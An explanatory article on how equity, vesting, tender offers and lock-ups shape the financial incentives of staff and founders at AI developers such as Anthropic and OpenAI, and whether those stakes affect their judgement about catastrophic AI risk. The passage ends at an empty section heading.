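# Equity stakes and personal financial incentives of AI company founders and staff

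## Company equity and the question it raises about risk

Companies that develop advanced AI systems pay many of their employees partly in equity, meaning shares of ownership in the company or rights to receive or buy such shares. Founders hold far more of it, and the people who judge whether a new system is safe often hold some too. Equity gains value as a company grows, so these people can profit from decisions that may also endanger the public. This raises the question of whether this incentive changes how they handle the danger.

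On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published its prospectus, which a US company must file before it first sells stock to the public. In it, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. When its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, about 5,100 of its 5,300 employees each held more than $1 million on paper, according to an outside estimate in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*.

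Companies that plan to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's 93 pages are still a lot compared with the 38 from SpaceX, which went public in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic linked its warning about catastrophic risks to advanced systems that people misuse or weaponise, or that operate with a high degree of autonomy. It added that people inside the company had raised the concern, as had outside researchers, regulators and policymakers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

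Some readers found the filing too mild, including the blogger thezvi, who complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The risk factors in a prospectus describe what could hurt a shareholder's investment, which partly explains the tone. Anthropic presented even a disaster at another developer as a source of bad publicity, public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". The prospectus is good evidence that the company thinks a catastrophe is possible enough to disclose, but it doesn't reliably indicate how likely its staff think one is.

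### What the instruments are

A company's valuation is the price of one share, or unit of ownership, multiplied by the number of shares. If a company has one million shares and investors have just paid $10 a share, its valuation is $10 million.

An engineer named Ruth joins a company and receives, in addition to her salary, a stock option and 200 restricted stock units (RSUs). The option is the right to buy 800 shares at a fixed exercise price of $10. Each RSU is a promise to deliver one share once she has met stated conditions, usually time in the job. The option makes Ruth a shareholder only when she uses it to buy shares, as Fidelity explains to employees. Its exercise price is $10 because that was the stock's fair market value on the day of the grant, and an option is tax-free to receive only if the two match, according to Holloway's *Stock Options*. Private companies often take that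 value from their latest funding round, according to CNNMoney.

Both grants vest over four years, meaning that a quarter of each becomes Ruth's own each year. Suppose the share price has reached $50 after two years. Ruth can pay $4,000 for 400 shares worth $20,000, a gain of $16,000. Her vested RSUs have given her another 100 shares worth $5,000, bringing the total to $21,000 before tax. An equal amount is still unvested, and she loses it if she resigns.

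If the price had dropped to $5 instead, she would not use the option, because she would be paying $10 for a share worth $5. Her 100 delivered shares would still be worth $500. An option therefore pays only the amount by which the share price exceeds the exercise price, while an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does.

Now the company sells 250,000 new shares at $50 each to raise money, which brings the total to 1.25 million shares and the valuation to $62.5 million. The 1,000 shares that Ruth will own if she stays the full four years, which are counted in the original million, fall from 0.1% of the company to 0.08%, a reduction called dilution. It costs her nothing if the new investors paid a fair price, because she has a smaller share of a company that now holds more cash.

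Ruth may struggle to turn any of this into money until the company lists on a stock market through an initial public offering (IPO). Public trading then sets a visible price every day and gives her a market to sell in once any restrictions on insiders end.

### Who gains and who decides

A share can carry economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights give the holder part of the company's value, through dividends or the price at which she sells. Voting rights let her vote on directors and certain large decisions. Every share in Ruth's company carries both, so the person with the largest financial stake also has the most votes.

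Companies can separate the two, and Anthropic has largely done so. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) list five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Investors in the public offering, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
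| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the seven founders organised; it holds a single share | 50.1% of the total on general stockholder matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose most of the board, have no financial interest in the company and so do not profit when the share price rises. The founders own a great deal of ordinary stock, but their joint 50.1% vote does not depend on how much of it they keep. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder could sell or give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still take part in that vote.

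Finding out who profits from a decision about risk and who controls it therefore requires looking at both shares and votes. Shareholders can also influence such decisions without voting. A researcher with a large equity grant and almost no formal vote may run the test that determines whether a model ships, or may choose how alarming to make a result sound in the report to management.

### Why the harm falls mostly on people without shares

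If a brewery expands too fast and fails, its shareholders lose their money and its workers lose their jobs. If its beer poisons customers, courts can make it pay damages, and its insurer will charge more or refuse to cover it the next year. Much of the loss falls, though late and imperfectly, on the people who took the risk.

This return path breaks down as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it has and its shareholders can ordinarily lose no more than their shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, little more than 1% of the previous year's world output of about $118 trillion, a World Bank figure cited by Mint. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reported. David Hsu, a Wharton School scholar of technology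 and entrepreneurship, told the broadcaster that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" and called it a governance issue. Economists call the costs that would fall on outsiders externalities.

Owning shares in an AI company doesn't change the danger a person faces from an AI catastrophe, but it gives her money if the company thrives. Someone outside the company faces the same danger without that potential gain. A shareholder who expects AI to kill her still has an excellent reason to stop it, whatever she owns. thezvi made a similar point about investors when comparing Anthropic's stock with its bonds. The two perform identically if AI kills everyone, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that outcome.

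Outsiders may also gain a great deal. Anthropic's case to investors includes leaps in curing disease and higher productivity across the economy, and most of the people who would live longer or earn more own none of its stock. Because outsiders receive some of the benefits and bear some of the harms, a company that looked only at its own profit could in principle be too cautious about a medicine or too bold about a weapon. But Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that widespread AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries, in which case some outsiders would lose even if no system malfunctioned.

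Equity can make people more careful about smaller accidents. If investigators traced a hack or a deadly misuse to one company's model, that company's share price would fall, and its staff's shares would lose value. This incentive is weakest for the outcomes that worry AI researchers most, because the shares cannot fall any further once an accident is bad enough to ruin the company. Beyond that point, a disaster that kills a million people costs shareholders no more stock than one that kills a thousand.

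Anthropic's legal form partly addresses this question. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and with its stated public purpose. Directors therefore have a legal reason to put other people's safety ahead of a sale. The duty does not change employees' financial position, because their shares may still lose value when the directors choose caution.

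### Three claims about what money does

People who worry about equity at AI companies tend to conflate three claims: that money changes what people choose, that it changes what they believe, and that it changes who stays at the company and who speaks up. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The first claim, about choice, is that equity leads people to accept more risk even when their estimate of the risk is the same. Suppose two researchers look at the same test results and both conclude that a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious disaster. The one with no shares wants to wait three months, while the one with $10 million in shares wants to release it. To support this claim, a study has to hold beliefs fixed, or at least measure them, and then show that people with more to gain go ahead at higher odds of disaster.

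Under the claim about belief, the second researcher reads the same results, finds the reassuring ones more convincing, and sincerely estimates the risk at 0.2% rather than 2%. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, often without noticing, in favour of the conclusion one would like to be true. Evidence for it has to come from people's estimates rather than their actions, and it has to account for selection. People who already think AI is fairly safe are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, so insiders could give lower estimates than outsiders before anyone receives a share.

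The remaining claim is that equity can affect a company's internal debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a company employs a hundred people and ten of them find its plans reckless. If those ten resign, the debate shifts in favor of the plans. It shifts the same way if they stay because half their equity has yet to vest and keep quiet because they fear losing it. The relevant evidence is records of who left and when, what the contracts said, and what people disclosed once they no longer had equity to lose.

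Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reported. His stake was worth more than $20 billion after the company's listing, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. His estimate counts against a crude form of the belief claim, that rich insiders simply deny the danger, but it does not rule out a subtler effect. Nobody knows what number he would give if he owned nothing, and a stake could leave a person's general estimate unchanged while making him more confident that his own company's next model is safe, or that the world is safer with his company in the race.

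Amodei has another explanation for the same facts, which seem at first to strongly support the claim about choice because few industries would tolerate a 10% chance of killing everyone. In his listing-day statement, which Hindustan Times quoted in *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*, he argued that a company which makes the right choices on safety and still succeeds will inspire its competitors to copy it. He also promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Someone who believed all of this would build AI with or without the shares, but someone who wanted the money could say the same things, so his decision to keep building is consistent with either motive. Giving up a large sum for the sake of caution would be better evidence of which one he has.

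IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs the private-share marketplace Hill, said Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that staff understood what they could forfeit by leaving. Low turnover is what one would expect if equity holds people in place, but also if employees of a fast-growing company like the work and believe in its purpose. Benson was offering his interpretation as a market participant, with no survey of staff behind it. Low turnover is also little evidence of whether staff keep quiet about risks. Anthropic has acknowledged that people inside the company have raised catastrophic risk, so at least some who stay do speak up internally.

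### The main developers and their owners

Who owns an AI developer partly determines how much a decision about AI affects its employees' wealth. In late 2026, the leading American developers have different ownership structures.

- Anthropic is a listed company whose business is AI.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. Investors valued it at $1.3 trillion in a recent funding round, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that it would list sooner or later, but that some things are easier for a private company while crucial safety decisions lie ahead, as askanews reported in *OpenAI, Altman*.
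- xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX listed in June.
- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its models in-house. Both parent companies have been on the stock market for many years.

A Google DeepMind researcher who holds Alphabet stock also owns part of a search, advertising and cloud business, so a delayed model will usually affect her wealth less than a similar delay would affect the wealth of an Anthropic or OpenAI employee with equity. She can also check the stock's price every day and sell vested shares on the open market. An OpenAI employee's holding is more concentrated, and there is no public market where she can sell it.

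## How staff are paid in equity and turn it into cash

Joan, an invented engineer, joins Anthropic in January 2023 and receives options on 10,000 shares at an exercise price of $5.20. In September 2026 Anthropic splits its stock ten for one, turning each share into ten shares worth a tenth as much, so she now has options on 100,000 shares at $0.52. Buying them all would cost her $52,000 either way. The split matters mainly to anyone comparing prices over time, who has to divide the older ones by ten. The $259 a share that investors paid in February 2026 becomes $25.91, for example. (All the Anthropic share prices that follow are in post-split terms.)

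### The grant

Joan's exercise price is typical for her year. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those granted in 2024 averaged $1.30, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that by the time of the listing, employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards.

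Joan's exercise price of $0.52 matched the stock's value on the day of the grant, so her entire gain comes from later growth in that value. At the offer price of $83, she gains 100,000 × ($83 − $0.52), or $8,248,000 before tax. A colleague with 100,000 options at the average exercise price of $2.91 gains 100,000 × ($83 − $2.91), or $8,009,000.

The difference is only 3%, so early employees did so well mainly because of the huge number of shares in a modest grant rather than the low exercise price. Joan's 100,000 shares were worth $52,000 when she received the options. An engineer who received $52,000 of RSUs in the summer of 2026, at about $64 each, got roughly 810 of them, worth $67,000 at the offer price. Companies can make later grants larger in dollars, but those grants would have to be enormous to match the early ones. Andrew Benson of the share marketplace Hill told CNN that joining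 early mattered more than being senior, IBTimes UK reported.

Early equity also went to staff outside research. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to manage executives' calendars and expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000. In the advertisement, Anthropic described equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to Financial Express.

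### Vesting and later grants

Suppose a quarter of Joan's options vest each January. When Anthropic lists in November 2026, 75,000 have vested. The other 25,000 would bring her about $2.1 million at the offer price, but they vest only if she still works there in January 2027.

Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September 2026, of which $73 billion had vested, Financial Express reported. The other $46 billion still depended on people staying. Anthropic also had $23.7 billion of RSU expense still to record at the end of June, over an average of about 2.1 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Accountants generally spread the expense of such awards over the period in which staff earn them, so the 2.1-year average roughly indicates how long the RSUs will give staff a reason to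 stay. The $23.7 billion is based on the RSUs' value when Anthropic granted them, and they become worth more to staff if the share price rises.

Some of the RSUs may also have depended on the listing. Anthropic said it would have recorded $2.9 billion of RSU expense at once if the offering had closed on 30 June. Such an expense would be expected if staff had already worked the required time but could not receive their shares until the company went public. An employee with these RSUs has a reason to want the company to list, and to list soon, as well as to want a high share price.

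A single four-year grant would give Joan less reason to stay as it vests, and by late 2026 little of it is left to vest. Companies respond by granting more shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reported that Anthropic's board approved about 91 million RSUs, worth $5.8 billion, after June 2026. If Joan received 8,000 of them, worth about $510,000 at the time, and they vest over four years, she has a reason to stay until 2030. Each grant has its own vesting schedule, so someone who receives one every year always has unvested shares.

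### The bidding for researchers

Competition between employers has made these grants larger and changed some of their terms. In June 2025 Sam Altman said on *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast, that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his staff that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. Neither man produced a contract, so the figure is best treated as OpenAI's description of a competitor's offers.

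That August OpenAI told some of its researchers and engineers that they would receive special awards, paid out over two years. It did not publish the amounts. Such an award works like unvested stock even when part of it is cash, because the employee has to stay to collect it.

OpenAI has also loosened its vesting rules. Technology companies commonly make new employees wait a year before any equity vests, a period called a cliff. OpenAI shortened the wait to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December, The Wall Street Journal reported. A researcher who objects to a launch in her fourth month, and resigns or is dismissed over it, now keeps the equity she has earned so far, whereas under a one-year cliff she would have kept none.

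Outside offers have a mixed effect on the incentive to take risks. A researcher who knows that a competitor will replace her unvested shares is freer to quarrel with her employer, because losing her job would cost her much less money. But if the competitor pays her in its own stock, she gains a financial stake in how fast that company grows.

### Selling before a listing

Before they go public, some companies hold a tender offer, in which staff may sell some of their shares at a set price to outside investors or to the company itself. Sales to investors don't affect the company's cash, but if the company buys the shares, it has less to spend on computers and salaries.

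Anthropic held a buyback of this kind in 2025, as The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported. Current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a maximum of $2 million each. Joan qualifies, and if the 20% limit applies to her 50,000 vested options, she can exercise 10,000 of them and sell the shares at about $5.61, the price in the March 2025 funding round. She receives $56,100, or $50,900 after paying the exercise price. At the offer price, the same shares would have been worth $830,000. An early employee who sold the full $2 million gave up stock that would have been worth almost $30 million at that price.

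OpenAI's share sales have been much larger. In October 2025 its staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion, with a reported limit of $30 million per person. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cited Bloomberg.

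Some reports of Anthropic's 2026 tender give a valuation of $350 billion and others give $380 billion, but both figures correspond to the same share price. Investors put $30 billion into the company that February, valuing it at $350 billion before the investment (pre-money) and $380 billion afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) specified that the lower figure was pre-money. In April, staff and other selected shareholders sold 179,883,540 shares at $25.9136 each, for about $4.66 billion.

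| Sale | Buyer | Amount | Valuation | Limits or demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The company | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | 20% of a person's shares, up to $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Investors | About $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Reported limit of $30 million a person |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Investors | About $4.66 billion | $350 billion pre-money | Investors wanted $6 billion |
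| OpenAI, August 2026 | The company | About $7 billion | $852 billion | No limit reported |

These sales weaken the argument that staff at a private company need a listing to get any money from their equity. By autumn 2026, many employees of both companies had already had a chance to cash out a life-changing sum. But Anthropic's 2025 limit was so low that its largest holders could sell only a small fraction of their equity.

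### The listing and the lock-up

Very little of the money in Anthropic's IPO went to existing shareholders. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that they had sold 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering, about 2%, and that the company had sold the rest. The listing gave most employees a public price for their shares and a timetable for selling them.

The timetable comes from the lock-up, a period after a listing during which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. It usually lasts three to six months. Anthropic used a staggered version, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* set out from the prospectus:

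- Directors, officers, current and former employees and consultants, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. That came to at most 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price.
- They may sell up to another 35% from the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. More shares become eligible in stages through 2027.
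- The seven founders generally have to wait until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or the 365th day after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings earlier, after the first-quarter results or on the 180th day, which falls in May 2027.

Once the first two windows have passed, most employees must also sell through a 10b5-1 plan, named after the US insider-trading rule that allows it. They commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date, then wait before selling. The law requires a wait of at least 30 days, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 for many of its staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Other large technology companies typically reserve such plans for senior executives and bar ordinary employees from trading only at certain times.

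Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. This could help with safety, because a company whose employees can sell shares at any time has a reason to limit who knows about a worrying test result that might move the share price. Under the plans, an engineer who learns of such a result cannot sell her stock the next day.

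However, she is still exposed to the share price until her sale goes through. If she has 20,000 shares due to sell in three weeks, she does better if bad news comes out after the sale than before it. The plan stops her from moving the sale, but she still has a reason to care when her team publishes its findings or whether a launch slips.

### How many people became rich

Hill estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic employees held more than $1 million, including as many as 2,800 with more than $10 million and about 600 with more than $100 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Sacra, another research firm, gave a much lower estimate of about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million.

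Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a valuation of $1.35 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed. Hill's figure covers equity in general, including some that staff have yet to earn. Both estimates come from models based on public information, and Reuters could not verify either because Anthropic does not disclose what individual employees hold. The number 2,800 also appears in both sets of figures with different meanings, which has led to some muddled headlines.

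IBTimes Australia reported that CNBC put the employees' combined stake at about $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million for each of the 5,300 staff. Rounded figures from the prospectus give a similar total of about $235 billion, with about $144 billion in options after subtracting the exercise price and about $91 billion in other awards. This method seems to leave out shares that employees already own outright, and it may include awards belonging to people who have left, so the average is rough.

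Few employees hold close to the average amount, either. If Hill is right that about 2,800 people hold more than $10 million, the median employee has a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The 600 largest holders raise the average. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 in 2024, which would bring him over $1.1 billion at the offer price.

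Even on Sacra's lower estimate, large stakes are unusually common at Anthropic. Mint noted that SpaceX's listing in June, after more than two decades as a private company, reportedly created about 4,400 millionaires among its 22,000 employees, or one in five. By Hill's figures, the proportion at Anthropic was 96%, less than six years after its founding. Anthropic would struggle to assemble a safety team from existing staff without including many people whose wealth depends on its share price.

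### What cashing out changes

Selling shares lets an employee move part of her wealth into assets that don't depend on her company, such as a house or an index fund, so she loses less money if a model is delayed. She may also find it easier to resign, since she can live on the money she has. Both effects should make it easier for her to be cautious, but their size depends on how much equity she still holds.

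Joan sold 10,000 shares in the 2025 buyback and none in the 2026 tender. On the first day of trading, she sells 10% of her 65,000 remaining vested options at the closing price of $97.17, earning about $628,000 after exercise costs. This brings her total from sales to about $679,000 before tax. She still has 58,500 vested options, 25,000 unvested options and 8,000 unvested RSUs, together worth about $8.8 million. A 10% fall in the share price would cost her $889,000, more than she has earned from all her sales.

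Such a fall is plausible, since the shares opened at $111.50 that day and closed 13% lower. When the next window opens in 2027, Joan can sell another 35% and still have more than half of what she held at the listing. Selling therefore weakens the incentive slowly for someone in her position, and new grants partly restore it.

Employees may be able to borrow against their shares to buy property, Mint reported, citing CNBC. Borrowing does not weaken their financial interest in the share price, because they keep all their stock and gain as much as before from any rise. A fall hurts them more than it would have without the loan, because they still owe the full amount.

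An employee who worries that a serious accident or new regulation will hurt the company has more reason to sell at the first opportunity than a colleague with an equal stake who doesn't. After a few tender offers, the employees with the most still at stake may therefore tend to be those who were most confident in the company to begin with. Nobody has published data on who sold at Anthropic or OpenAI that would test this.

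### What holding on in 2026 may show

Anthropic's April tender fell short by more than a fifth because staff would not sell enough shares. onvista's *Anthropic beendet Verkaufsrunde* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, suggested that employees wanted to keep more of their stock for the expected listing and were optimistic about revenue. Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $19 billion in March and passed $30 billion shortly afterwards.

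The tender price was also low. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported that on 15 April, days after news of the shortfall, investors were offering to fund Anthropic at about $800 billion or more, over twice the valuation in the tender. In May the company raised money at $58.90 a share, 2.3 times the $25.91 that employees could have sold for weeks earlier. Employees who suspected there was this much demand had a good reason to wait, whatever they thought about AI.

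It's tempting to conclude that staff who kept their shares must have thought AI was fairly safe. This doesn't follow. Imagine an employee who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and that otherwise her shares will triple. If she sells, she has a 90% chance of living to spend the cash. If she holds, she has a 90% chance of living to spend three times as much. Holding is better, and it would still be better if she put the chance of extinction at 50%. Extinction drops out of the comparison, as it does in thezvi's point about stock and bonds. (She might prefer to sell if she expected the end within a year or two and wanted to enjoy the money first.)

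Holding shares is better evidence of what employees believe about dangers that would ruin the company but not the world. An employee who expected a long pause in development, strict regulation or a scandal over a deadly accident should have wanted to sell in April, because those events would reduce the value of the shares but not of cash. Those who kept their stock probably considered such outcomes unlikely or thought the possible gains outweighed them. Some may have held only to postpone the decision or the tax bill.

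The listing may eventually provide better evidence, since staff could then sell at a public price without expecting a far higher private offer the following month. IBTimes UK reported that it was not yet clear how many had used the first-day window. Whatever their reasons, employees who declined to sell in April went into the summer with more of their wealth dependent on the company's next decisions than if they had sold.

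## What founders and chief executives own

The average Anthropic employee held about $44 million of equity at the listing, and each of the company's seven founders held about 450 times as much. Ownership at the top is divided much less evenly at OpenAI, where the president has a stake worth tens of billions of dollars and the chief executive has almost no equity.

### Anthropic's seven founders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held the fewest shares of Anthropic's seven founders before the listing, with 240.6 million, and Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, held the most, with 244.2 million, according to Financial Express. Each founder's stake was 3.6% or 3.7% of the Class A stock. Sloan reported in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that each stake was only about 1.3% of the whole company after counting the other share classes and the shares that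 staff can still claim through options and awards.

Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, 1.4% of their holding, for about $280 million at $83 a share. Amodei kept 237,259,602 shares, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price. A 10% move from that price changes the value of his stake by almost $2 billion, seven times what he received from the sale. A one-cent move changes it by $2.4 million, more than his annual salary of $1.38 million. The 13% fall during the first day of trading reduced the value of his stake by $3.4 billion.

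If delaying a model's release by three months reduced the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper. Because their stakes are nearly identical, none of them would have a financial reason to argue for the delay if the others opposed it. This includes Christopher Olah, who leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and owns slightly more than the chief executive.

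Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, sold some shares in the 2025 buyback and the April 2026 tender, Sloan reported. In June 2025 each also received 1,717,000 RSUs that depended on the listing, according to Financial Express. Those RSUs were worth $143 million at the offer price, less than 1% of either sibling's total stake, so they probably gave the two little extra reason to want to go public. Anthropic told investors that it pays its executives mostly in equity to retain them and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*.

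### A hired executive

Krishna Rao joined Anthropic as chief financial officer in 2024, three years after its founding. At the listing he held about 9.5 million shares, or 4% of a founder's holding, nearly all as options he could already exercise. A 10% move in the share price changes the value of his stake by about $79 million, 63 times his annual salary of $1.25 million. Financial Express reported that he sold some shares in the April tender and none in the listing.

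His official pay for 2025 was only $720,250, because he received no new equity that year. But between June and December, Anthropic's valuation of its shares rose from $2.38 to $17.66 each, which added more than $200 million to the value of the options he already had. The annual pay table doesn't include that gain, so it leaves out nearly all of his financial incentive.

Rao has less at stake than a founder but would lose more by resigning, because a founder who resigned would keep almost everything. About 5 million of the 14 million options Rao received on joining were still unvested at the listing, and those unvested options were worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. He received another 1.1 million options and 1.9 million RSUs in February 2026, according to Financial Express. His contract gives him some extra vesting if the company dismisses him without cause or if he leaves for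 "good reason". Contracts usually limit that phrase to events such as a demotion or a pay cut, so it may not cover a resignation over safety.

Some of the directors who oversee these executives also own shares. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 as a nominee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose disinterested trustees can choose directors who have a stake in the company. He holds 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the offer price. A company he owns with his wife bought most of them for about $10 million. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and another director, holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000.

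### Sam Altman's missing stake

In May 2023 Sam Altman testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

Sam Altman's answer to the senators was true of shares in his own name. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also has what he calls "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. The stake is probably too small to affect his decisions, but it made his answer slightly incomplete.

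In September 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman about 7% of the company as part of a restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, confirmed that directors had discussed whether to compensate Altman with equity but said they had not discussed specific figures. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit foundation that controls it received about 26%, Microsoft received about 27%, and staff and other investors received the rest. Altman received no equity in the restructuring.

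Sam Altman has said he regrets not taking equity in OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said at the DealBook Summit in late 2026 that he had urged Altman to take equity when they were setting up the company's structure. "I should have listened to Greg," Altman said, as NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reported. Altman's salary is about $76,000.

The public cannot yet learn from OpenAI's filings what Sam Altman holds in the company. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to US regulators in 2026, and it must publish a version at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027.

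A table of OpenAI's shareholders that leaked in spring 2026 had "TBD" next to Altman's name, according to Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?*. That might mean a grant was still under discussion. The table is weak evidence, because nobody has confirmed that it's authentic, and the same article credits another founder with more than four times the stake he later described in court.

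### What Musk v. OpenAI disclosed

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. The trial in spring 2026 forced several people to describe their holdings under oath for the first time.

Brockman testified that his OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The stake was about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation, almost three times the share of Anthropic that each Anthropic founder owns. In September, Forbes estimated his total wealth at $25.5 billion, more than Altman's but less than the stake value Brockman had testified to, according to Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore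 di OpenAI* (2026). Forbes often discounts shares in private companies, which could explain why its estimate was lower than Brockman's.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used Brockman's journal to argue that Brockman had wanted the money all along. In 2017, while the founders were debating whether to make OpenAI a for-profit company, Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He told the court that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission", according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). He added that he had received the equity in 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was far from certain, and that he had not taken part in the board's vote on it.

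The journal shows that Brockman thought about becoming very rich, but he may still have cared more about something else. His defence about timing is also reasonable, since few people in 2018 would have joined an AI nonprofit to make $30 billion. But that defence only addresses why he joined. He now stands to gain or lose $3 billion when OpenAI's value moves by 10%, and this could affect his judgement whatever his motives were eight years ago. Brockman said he was "not sure how those two are connected" when Molo's side asked whether a listing would make his stake more valuable.

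The trial also uncovered financial ties that would not appear in a list of OpenAI's shareholders. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reported three of them:

- In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, the private firm that manages Altman's own investments. It was worth $10 million at the time. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result.
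- Brockman owned shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, while OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on its products. He had also argued for OpenAI to buy the company or merge with it. He said he had told colleagues about the investment, though not Musk directly.
- Brockman has a stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars.

OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified that his shares in the company were worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He left in May 2024 to found a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, so he profits if either company does well. He confirmed that he had turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI when it was a small nonprofit. Because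 he gave up a known sum, this is some of the better evidence in the case that at least one founder joined for reasons other than money.

Musk was not a neutral accuser. He owns a competing AI developer and was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with emails in which he had supported a for-profit structure, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. The jury rejected the suit on 18 May because he had brought it too late. It did not decide whether Brockman or anyone else had put money before the mission, so the testimony about their holdings is more useful than the lawyers' arguments about their motives.

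### Founders with other fortunes

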